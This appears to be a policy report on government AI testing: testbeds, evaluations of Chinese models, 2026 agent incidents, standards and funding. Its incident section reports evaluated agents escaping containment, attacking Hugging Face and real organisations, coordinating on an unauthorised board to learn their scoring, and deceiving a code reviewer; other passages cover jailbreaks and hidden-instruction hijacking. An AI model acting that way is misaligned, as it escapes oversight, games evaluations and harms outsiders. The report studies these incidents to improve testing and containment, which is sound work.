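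NIST may be slow to choose tests in which a wrong answer would injure somebody, because in the early phases it will select data providers partly by how easily it can add their tests. This criterion is sensible while NIST is learning, but it favours simple image tasks. NIST could avoid the bias by reserving a few early places for safety-critical tests.

### What the other testbeds add

| Testbed | What it measures | Who uses it | What it produces |
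|---|---|---|---|
| Dioptra (NIST) | How far attacks degrade a model, and how well defences work | Anyone who downloads the software | Free software; users keep their own results |
| ARIA (NIST) | Risks and effects when people use an AI system | Developers and other organisations | Methods and resources for evaluation |
| Testing and Experimentation Facilities (EU) | How products work in realistic settings | Companies, especially small ones | Mainly results for the company that asked |
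| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards of advanced models | The institute's own staff, usually with the developer's agreement | Research reports and open-source tools |

Dioptra can test how well defences protect a model from attacks, which AITE doesn't do. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers can swap datasets, models, attacks and defences. For example, a hospital could alter X-rays slightly to mislead the software that reads them, then add a defence and see how many errors it prevents. NIST released Dioptra as free software on 26 July 2024. Each user chooses the data and settings, so two hospitals would get comparable results only if they agreed on these first.

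NIST launched ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) two months before it released Dioptra. ARIA's pilot combined ordinary model tests with red teaming and field tests, in which people used the systems for everyday purposes. In one scenario, a chatbot had to discuss television series without giving away their plots, a harmless stand-in for any system that must protect information. Field tests can reveal problems that questions with fixed answers do not, such as a doctor trusting X-ray software too much, but they are harder to repeat because people behave differently each time. In March 2026, NIST described ARIA as providing resources to organisations that evaluate their own systems, so ARIA is unlikely to produce a public ranking.

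The EU has co-funded four Testing and Experimentation Facilities since 2023, for healthcare, farming and food, manufacturing, and cities. Each is a network of sites where a company could try its product in real conditions, such as X-ray software in a working hospital or a farm robot in a field. Neither NIST's servers nor a benchmark can offer this. The facilities exist largely to help companies bring products to market. Regulators could use the evidence in their decisions if the EU required the sites to use common measures and share the failures they found, but a company that pays for help will normally want to keep its failures private.

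Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models for some of the riskiest abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks. It also publishes its tools, including software for sandboxes, which are isolated environments where agents can run programs without reaching other systems. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. The testbed therefore depends on the goodwill of those companies, which could end the institute's access if they fell out with it.

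### Keeping agents inside the test

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

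That motive matters for testbeds like AITE, because an agent that wanted a better score would look for their sequestered data and hidden scoring rules. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* connected AITE's launch with the renewed demand for secure testing after the break-in. AITE's blind data can keep a model from memorising answers, but it can't prevent an agent from attacking the computer that stores them, so NIST would have to keep the answers and the scoring program on machines that no agent could reach.

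On 28 July, security staff at AISI, a government evaluator, noticed unusual traffic leaving a test of cyber abilities. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving a reviewer. The reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

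The causes differed. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off some of the developers' safeguards. Irregular, a private company that tests models for leading developers, had left internet access open by mistake, and some models used it to attack real systems, as Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges. A rule covering only sandbox escapes would have applied only to the OpenAI incident.

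AISI's account is especially useful because it describes ordinary mistakes. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. Nobody was watching the runs live. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected it three days later. Staff then stopped the tests within an hour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. A badly built task can therefore be dangerous as well as invalid, and evaluators should confirm that a task can be solved within the rules before they start.

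Evaluators and developers have since tightened their rules:

- AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had added stricter internet controls and live monitoring, and was able to resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).
- Anthropic found that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).
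- OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also promised to review how outside testers work with its models, including when they may use the internet, when they must stop and how they report incidents, OpenAI wrote after the AISI incident.

An agent that cannot search the web during a test may appear less capable than it would be if a real attacker used it, which could lead a government to underestimate the danger. Evaluators can make the test more realistic with local copies of websites and software, or with access to approved sites, which the American testing centre allows. In most cases they should accept that the test will still be less realistic than an attack, because an agent that escaped could harm people who never agreed to take part.

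*Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published last November, advises evaluators to work out in advance how an agent might misuse its tools, give it only the permissions it needs, use passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions or on a model's built-in safeguards. To follow this guidance, the benefits office would need a copy of the payment system with no connection to a bank, invented claimants whose addresses reach nobody, and a staff member who watches the test and can stop it. The office should still tell the agent not to contact real people, but the test should stay safe even if the agent ignores this instruction.

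Containment may be one of the easier parts of AI testing to standardise. An inspector can check whether a test computer can reach the internet, and time the shutdown, without settling how to measure a model's honesty. A government could make these checks a condition of funding or hosting a testbed now, while methods for measuring the models themselves are still developing. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is working with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, though it does not intend to make them compulsory.

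## What do governments learn from testing the most capable models?

Governments test the leading AI models mainly to find out whether the models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. Governments have learned a good deal about what these models can do and how they compare, but less about whether the models' safeguards work. They keep many of their findings to themselves.

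### Testing by agreement

The American testing centre, CAISSI (called CAISI until this autumn), can test unreleased models only when companies agree. It signed its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. Each company promised access to major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

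Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). Removing the safeguards makes sense because if a model refuses to attack a practice network, testers can't tell whether it could have succeeded.

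By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. But the assessments of individual models that NIST lists among the centre's news for 2026 are all of Chinese models. This is probably because Chinese companies usually publish their models' weights (the numbers that define a model), so the centre can test them without asking permission, whereas an American company that gives it access to an unreleased model is likely to expect discretion. Outsiders cannot tell what the centre found in the American models or whether the companies changed anything as a result.

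NIST says the centre focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre also looks for back doors in foreign models. To get expertise it lacks, it chairs a taskforce called TRAINS, which includes the Defense and Energy departments and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce also covers nuclear security and critical infrastructure, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

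This remit leaves out most of the failures that would worry a hospital or a benefits office, such as X-ray software missing collapsed lungs or an agent paying claims it should have referred. Checking for those failures is up to buyers, regulators and other NIST programmes such as the AITE testbed.

### How far behind was DeepSeek?

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights. It ran the model on rented chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a public science test.

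CAISI then compared the model with American ones on nine benchmarks in five fields. It had chosen the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Two of the nine used tasks that the public cannot see: PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language, and a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The table shows six of the nine.

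| Benchmark | Tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
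| Combined score, all nine | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI calculated the combined score by estimating the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty together, using the simple model from NIST's statistical guidance, and giving each of the five fields equal weight. On its capability scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten.

GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek, so its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times better (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had indicated that it matched models only two months old.

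The two software tests suggest one reason for the difference. DeepSeek was five points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the public test but 16 points behind on the secret one, PortBench. One would expect this if DeepSeek had trained on the public tasks or tuned its model to do well on them. It is not proof, because PortBench may require different skills, and DeepSeek also did badly on the cyber test, whose tasks are public. CAISI's results are better evidence that a developer's choice of benchmarks can make its model look better than it is.

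The eight-month figure is less reliable than it looks because it gives mathematics, where DeepSeek beat Claude Opus 4.6, the same weight as cyber skills, where DeepSeek was far behind. A government worried about cyberattacks should give cyber skills much more weight. CAISI also limited how much text a model could process on each agent task, to make the comparison fair, but an attacker can pay for more. DeepSeek cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, by as much as 53%, so an attacker could also afford more attempts.

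### A model that refused only the obvious requests

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested whether another Chinese model would refuse to help an attacker, which the DeepSeek assessment did not test. The results depended heavily on how testers asked for help.

In one test, CAISI sent 30 requests for help with cyberattacks to GLM-5.2, each with a plainly stated malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. In another test, the model worked as an agent on ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack. These tasks had no openly malicious purpose, and the model refused none of them.

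A government that ran only the first test might have concluded that the safeguards were fairly good, even though an attacker could get past them by leaving out the motive. But a refusal in the second test would have hindered security staff, who build such attacks to check their own systems. The two results together are therefore more useful than a single safety score.

CAISI's biology test has a different weakness. It measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. A model that confidently gave useless instructions would look as dangerous as one that gave correct ones.

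Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, so even a good result on safeguards is little evidence that the model would withstand determined attackers. CAISI acknowledged this and treated its results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

CAISI has reported favourable results for Chinese models as well as faults, though readers may suspect it of looking only for faults because the centre also tracks America's competition with China. NIST published the centre's first DeepSeek report, in 2025, under the headline *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In later assessments, CAISI reported DeepSeek's lower costs and found that none of 31 publicly known attacks could hijack GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent. It also publishes enough about its settings for others to repeat many of the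 tests.

### What Britain and America found together

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work, also without legal power to demand models. In July 2026 the two governments tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model came out and four days before Moonshot was due to release its weights. Neither government could stop the release, but the assessment gave network defenders a short warning.

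One test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Models got credit for each step towards a full attack, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 never reached the last step, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In the other test, a model had to break into a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the top two completed it in six and seven of their ten attempts.

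One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, at 95% confidence. The result shows that Kimi K3 can sometimes complete the simulated attack, which is what matters most to a defender, since an attacker can keep trying. It shows much less about how often a real attack would work, because the simulated network had no staff or software defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

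The two institutes also share software and methods. CAISI used Inspect, a free evaluation program published by the British institute, to run its agents on DeepSeek. Both institutes switch off some of the safeguards on American models to measure the most those models can do, limit how much text a model may process, and combine results with the same kind of statistics. Inspect has arguably done more than any published standard to make the two countries' results comparable, because it settles details that a document might leave open. But a mistake in Inspect could mislead both governments in the same way, so their agreement isn't fully independent evidence.

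Evaluators who share tools can still get different scores. The joint assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the Chrome test, while CAISI's own report, dated two weeks earlier, gave it 21.4%, plus or minus 0.9. Different settings could explain the gap, which would not change the ranking. But if a regulator had set a limit of 23%, the model would have been above it in the joint assessment and below it in CAISI's report.

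### Comparing laboratories in more countries

More governments work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

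Members have run several joint tests, including one in 2025 on AI agents working in different languages. The main aim was to improve the methods by finding out why laboratories get different results from what should be the same test. ISO committees use similar interlaboratory testing to check a draft method, but SC 42 mostly lacks this kind of evidence for general AI models.

NIST reported that the Network published a list of key practices and open questions in early 2026. The Network's advice draws partly on AI 800-2, NIST's draft on automated benchmarks, so an American draft influenced practice elsewhere within months and without a formal vote. However, governments that disagree with the advice can ignore it, and no company has to show that it complied.

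The open questions may be the more valuable half of the list. Standards committees rarely publish what they do not know how to measure. A research funder could use these questions to decide what to fund, and a committee could use them to decide what to leave out of a standard for now.

### What Executive Order 14409 added

The tests described so far produce scores but set no threshold. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for one. It gives the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up "a classified benchmarking process" for AI models' cyber capabilities. They must also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". NIST has only a consulting role.

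Developers who take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The partners can then use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. An earlier draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

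Thirty days is probably enough for the kind of assessment CAISI already does, since its report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release. Thirty days would be too short for an experiment with hundreds of human participants, and it leaves little time to fix any problems the testers find.

The threshold also has a narrower purpose than the pass mark a health ministry might set for X-ray software. A model that crosses it has shown enough skill at cyberattacks to deserve a closer look, but it has not failed, and the developer may still release it because the framework is voluntary. The law firm Skadden's briefing *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the framework could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight. Stronger oversight would require Congress or a regulator to say what happens when a covered model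 is found too dangerous to release.

### Can anyone check a classified test?

The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to catch mistakes. It adds that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, although partners get the most advanced models before their competitors do.

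The history of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator with a possible back door, supports this objection. NIST relied on the NSA's expertise, and outsiders found the problem only because the design was public. Mistakes in AI tests are also common enough that we should expect some in classified benchmarks. When CAISI's staff read the records from one of their own cyber benchmarks, they found that at least 4.8% of attempts had succeeded by crashing the target computer instead of exploiting the intended weakness. A similar fault in a classified benchmark could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold, and the developer would have no way to find out why.

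Governments have good reasons to keep at least part of the process secret. A realistic cyber test may contain unpatched security flaws, and publishing them would help attackers. Secret tasks are also harder to train on, as the DeepSeek results suggest. If the government published both the tasks and the threshold, a developer could avoid the 30-day review by adjusting its model to score just below the threshold.

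These reasons for secrecy apply to the tasks and perhaps to the exact threshold, but not to the number of tasks, how the agencies calculate a score, or how often a model gets the same result when tested again. NIST keeps the photographs in its face recognition tests secret but publishes its methods and results. The centre is working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, which might eventually let outsiders check a test without seeing its contents.

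The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or MITRE's security centre, to assess the evaluation standards within the secrecy rules. Government agencies would keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. But the Defense Department funds them, and the NSA is part of that department, so they would be well placed to find technical errors but less well placed to tell the NSA that its whole approach was wrong. Adding a reviewer from outside the department would be better. CAISSI is an obvious candidate, and so is the British institute, if the two governments can agree on sharing the material.

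### Does any of this become a standard?

So far the centre has mostly turned its experience into voluntary guidance. It did so most quickly after July's incidents with agents under test. By October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA had published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which lists ten practices for preventing and handling such incidents. For example, evaluators should discard each computing set-up after one test, limit agents to intended communication channels, and expect agents to find and exploit security mistakes.

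The definition of a "control incident" may be the most useful part for a future standard. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set, whether or not those actions harm an outsider. This covers both OpenAI's agents, which escaped from their test, and the British institute's, which already had internet access. Once organisations share a definition, they can count incidents and compare the totals.

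The definition leaves out cases where an attacker gave the instruction. If a benefits agent paid an ineligible claimant, the payment could be a control incident if the agent acted on its own initiative, but it would be a security attack if the agent followed an instruction hidden in a payslip. The distinction helps engineers because they would repair the two faults differently, but a city that wants to know how much money it has lost would need to count both.

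NIST, NSA and CISA leave a severity scale for incidents to future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says the agency also plans to update SP 800-61, its established guide to cybersecurity incidents, after a May workshop with more than 400 participants. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI systems, which it hopes will inform other standards.

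The draft on "uplift", SP 2400-801, deals with measurement more directly. NIST released it on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. Benchmarks like those CAISI used for DeepSeek measure what a model can do by itself, but an uplift test must account for people who could have found the same information elsewhere and people who cannot use what the model provides.

Measuring uplift typically requires an experiment with people. Suppose 100 novices try to break into a practice network with an AI model's help, and another 100 try with only a search engine. If 30 succeed in the first group and 20 in the second, the measured uplift is 10 percentage points. Its standard error is:

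√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) ≈ 6.1 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −2 to +22 points, so even with 200 participants the testers could not rule out that the model made no difference. To narrow the margin to ±5 points, they would need about 570 people in each group. Agreeing on methods internationally would be especially valuable here, because few governments can afford to repeat such an experiment when another country's laboratory has used different tasks or a different kind of novice.

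For now, the process ends there. NIST writes these documents itself, and nobody has to follow them. To turn the uplift draft into an international standard, somebody would have to propose it to SC 42, whose series on AI testing has no part on uplift. The work could then take another three years. The work on classified benchmarks cannot become an international standard, because experts from dozens of countries have to read a draft before they can vote on it.

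The speed of AI progress is a further obstacle. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks in June 2026. Kimi K3 overtook it in July, and in September CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). A set of cyber tasks that a committee adopted in 2027 would probably be too easy by 2030.

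CAISI's testing practices would stay useful longer than the specific tasks it sets for models. A standard could require evaluators to choose their benchmarks before seeing results, reproduce one of the developer's own scores to check the set-up, state which safeguards were on, and report the limits on computing along with the margin of error. The centre has already done all of this in its published assessments, so a committee would be writing down practices that have been tried, which Europe's JTC 21 has rarely been able to do. These requirements would fit well in the TEVV zero draft, but NIST has decided to keep specific methods out of the draft's main text.

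A purchasing rule could attach consequences to the tests sooner. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, evaluate AI before agencies acquire it. If the GSA refused to buy from developers whose models had not been tested this way, developers would have a commercial reason to take part.

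## Who pays for the tests, and how does the money shape them?

An AI test costs money for as long as people rely on it, because somebody has to maintain it. Governments can fund tests through an agency's budget, grants, prizes, fees, agreements with companies or their own purchasing. The choice affects which tests get built and whether anyone maintains them.

### What the $55 million was for

America's 2026 spending on all of NIST's AI research and measurement is $55 million, and the centre that tests advanced models gets less than a fifth of it. Some sources, including Granted AI, a website for people seeking grants, describe the whole amount as spending on AI standards.

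Congress attached a statement to its 2026 spending act to direct how agencies divide their money. The statement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, provides "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI work and "up to $10,000,000" for the testing centre. Because the second amount is a maximum, NIST could have spent less than $10 million on the centre. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more money, makes this less clear by describing the $10 million as allocated.

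In the end NIST budgeted slightly more than both figures. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts its AI budget at $56 million for 2026, up from $51 million in 2025, and the centre's existing funding at $11 million. The administration wants $73 million for AI in 2027, and the whole increase, apart from an inflation adjustment, would go to the centre. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed much less for the centre, part of it for grants to secure AI chips and verify their location. A separate House bill would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

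| Source of the figure | Amount for the centre | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 spending act | Up to $10 million | Law since January 2026 |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | Proposal |
| House spending bill for 2027 | Up to $15 million | Proposal |
| House bill to establish the centre in law | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | Advanced in committee, June 2026 |

The last of these would only authorise spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own spending bill on 12 November. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The centre is more than two months into its financial year and still does not know its budget.

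### How many tests does $27 million buy?

Britain's AI Security Institute has had about £66 million a year, roughly eight times the American centre's 2026 budget. Some of that money pays for outside research, so the difference in spending on tests is smaller.

Automated benchmarks cost far less to run than experiments with people. In 2025 a team led by Princeton researchers ran 21,730 attempts by AI agents, across nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or less than $2 each. An uplift experiment with two groups of 570 people would cost $570,000 in payments to participants if each received $500, plus the cost of designing the tasks and marking the results.

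NIST expects the proposed $16 million increase to raise the number of published reports on leading models in 2027 from four to eight. That is $4 million per additional report. By 2029 it expects 12 reports instead of five, which lowers the figure to about $2.3 million. Both figures overstate the cost of a report, because the same staff also run unpublished tests and write guidance.

The number of reports is also the only performance measure NIST attached to the increase. A manager who must deliver eight reports a year will tend to prefer tests that take three weeks, and gets no credit for maintaining a set of secret test cases. NIST could correct this cheaply by also counting the test sets it maintains and how often it repeats old tests.

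Most of the cost of testing is staff. The increase would pay for 34 new posts, including five evaluation scientists and two specialists in cyberattacks. Only one of the posts, "AI Standards Architect", has "standards" in its title. The salaries would be about $144,000 or $169,000, and leading AI companies pay such staff several times as much. In March 2026 NIST asked its outside advisers how it could recruit AI researchers faster.

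### What the budget's authors want tested

About $11 million of the increase requested by the administration would pay for rapid tests of what American and foreign models can do, including any threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

Elected governments are entitled to set priorities, and cyberattacks are a sensible one. "American values" is a much worse subject for a measurement agency, because Americans disagree about what it means. A test of it would have the same weakness as the "harmlessness" benchmarks that Bean and colleagues criticised, and the government funding the agency also has a preferred result.

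The request would also cut $52.9 million from NIST's fundamental and applied measurement science, more than three times what it would add for AI. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) describes a shift of money away from standards. NIST's request the year before (NIST, 2025) would have cut $125.5 million from its laboratories and $20.7 million from standards coordination and special programmes, but Congress refused, according to a summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee.

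*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that funding for NIST's own research fell by $13.25 million in the 2026 budget, while $405.3 million from the same account went to outside projects that members of Congress had chosen. The House committee's plan for 2027 includes up to $8 million for training emergency crews to fly drones, more than half the maximum it would give the testing centre.

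The same plan assigns NIST work on AI but doesn't specify funding for it. NIST would have to produce a security framework for AI systems and guidance on open-source models within 180 days of the act. The committee only "encourages" NIST to support university computing testbeds. An agency with tight deadlines and no extra money will write documents, and the Wilson Center found that documents made up most of the progress on the AI Action Plan.

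Even so, tests funded from a measurement agency's budget have the best record of producing durable data. NIST's text-search and face-recognition tests both lasted long enough to show change over time, and neither had to earn money from the companies it tested. An AI testbed would be more secure with its own budget line and several years' funding at once, since developers could otherwise wait for a hostile Congress to close it. At the moment, some developers want the testbed to continue, and AI companies were among the signatories of a letter asking for more NIST funding, according to ARI, an advocacy group that organised it.

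### Grants produce papers

In 2023 the National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million, some of it from the funder Open Philanthropy, to 11 projects on the safety of AI systems that learn from data. The foundation also received $30 million in 2026 for a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power and other resources for AI.

Grants suit problems that nobody yet knows how to measure, such as whether an agent will stay within its authority in an unfamiliar job. A university can try an idea that fails, which is hard for a testing centre with a quota of reports. But academics build careers on publications, so once the paper is out and the student who wrote the code has graduated, a benchmark can stay online for years with uncorrected mistakes. A funder could reserve a tenth of each grant for upkeep, paid only while the test stays in use. On a grant of $1 million, that would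 cover a part-time maintainer for a couple of years.

American grants may become less useful for testing. Only $829,000 of the proposed increase for AI at NIST is for grants. The request would also bar the use of federal money to publish research unless a statute requires publication or an agency approves it in advance. Researchers could still post results online for free, but an agency that disliked a finding could refuse to pay for journal publication. The foundation's total for 2027 is also undecided. Senate appropriators proposed a modest increase, unlike the House (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*).

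### Defence money, energy money and prizes

The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, can pay for tests that are too expensive for a university. It gave $29.5 million in prizes in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws in software that much of the internet depends on. In the final, the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted, and 18 real ones.

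The prize money rewarded the systems, but DARPA had to build a demanding test to choose the winners. Because the organisers knew which flaws had been planted, they could count those that every team missed, which is impossible with ordinary software. A prize competition is a good way to get a test built quickly, but the test covers what the sponsor cares about, and a defence agency has little reason to plant errors in rent claims.

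Prizes can pay for tests directly. SafeBench, a competition run by the Center for AI Safety, offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks. One winner was AgentDojo, which measures whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. The American testing centre had already adapted it for its own experiments. Such prizes identify and publicize good work, but they pay after the work is finished, so entrants need other funding to do it. They also don't require winners to maintain their benchmarks.

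The Energy Department's laboratories have some of the world's largest computers, but most of the new money connected with them is for using AI. Granted AI reports that NIST and MITRE, a non-profit that runs federal research centres, put $20 million into centres for AI in manufacturing and in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. In August 2026 NIST joined the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to speed up science with AI, through these centres (NIST, 2026). These AI centres could learn a good deal about how AI fails in factories if someone asked them to record the failures.

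In July 2026, the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That is almost 90 times NIST's AI budget for the year. If the government required 1% of the pledge to go to testing AI systems before scientists used them, it would provide $50 million for testing.

### When companies contribute

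Under a cooperative research and development agreement, an American government laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and data to a joint project. The law doesn't let it pay its partner, but the partner may contribute money as well as people. The testing centre has such agreements, or similar ones for sharing data, with METR, the company Scale AI, the think tank RAND and several universities. More than 290 organisations belong to a consortium under a single agreement.

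These agreements let the centre borrow expertise and use private benchmarks that it could not afford to build, and it can share improved versions of them. But partners decide what to offer. Scale AI sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, so its tests will tend to cover abilities that developers pay to measure. The agreements are also a poor source of public evidence, because the law allows some commercially sensitive results to stay secret for up to five years, and an AI model is usually obsolete by then.

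Fees can give an agency a steadier income. The House committee expects the US Patent and Trademark Office to collect $5.16 billion in fees in 2027, about four times what it recommends for all of NIST. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a closer parallel. In the 2025 financial year, it charged $24,335 to review a medical device similar to one already on sale, which is the usual route for X-ray software.

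Such fees work because companies can't sell the product without applying. NIST's AI tests are voluntary, and a charge would give companies with weak products another reason to stay away. If the centre had to recover its $11 million from 40 evaluations a year, each would cost $275,000. Google could pay that easily, but a university that had released a free model could not. Fees also give the industry a say in how the agency works. The FDA negotiates its device fees with manufacturers every five years, and the time it takes to review a product is part of the bargain. Manufacturers get faster decisions, while nobody at the table has a comparable interest in a longer test. (Paying private auditors raises a sharper version of this problem.)

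The European Union and its member states share the cost of four Testing and Experimentation Facilities, which have a combined budget of about €220 million over five years from 2023. Roughly half comes from the EU. National co-funding gives governments a reason to keep the sites running. But the facilities test what their customers ask about, and they will depend more on customers when the first grants end. Small companies can get discounts, which the EU could make conditional on publishing failures without the company's name. A start-up would then get a discounted trial of its farm robot, and farmers would learn how such robots fail.

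### The unpaid work behind a standard

Writing a standard also costs money, most of it in salaries that employers keep paying while their staff work on a committee. A rough estimate can be made from NIST's budget, in which the "AI Standards Architect" would earn $143,913 a year and benefits for the new staff add about 37% to salaries. If a similar expert spent a fifth of the working week on one standard for three years, the time would cost about $118,000. Two trips abroad a year at $3,000 each would bring the total to about $136,000.

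A large software company can recover this cost if the standard suits its products, but a patients' charity cannot. The average subsidy from the EU's StandICT programme would cover less than a tenth of the cost.

The imbalance affects what the tests cover as well as how strict they are. A supplier's engineer knows how to measure a model's accuracy, but a caseworker knows that claims go wrong when a tenant moves mid-month, and a hospital porter may know which scanner staff avoid. Without caseworkers and porters, the committee can agree in good faith on a test that leaves out the most common failures. Poorer countries face the same costs with smaller budgets, even though their hospitals may use the same software with older equipment.

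The House committee encourages NIST to support standards led by the private sector, but specifies no funding for people who can't afford to take part. Paying for 20 independent experts to take part would cost about $2.7 million over three years, or less than 2% of NIST's AI budget each year. The experts would need to disclose their other clients, since a consultant can accept a public subsidy and still work for a supplier.

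### What can a buyer demand?

Under American law, an agency uses a contract to obtain something for its own use and a grant to support work that benefits the public. A supplier with a contract can promise a product that works, but a university with a grant promises to do research and usually has no power to change the models it studies.

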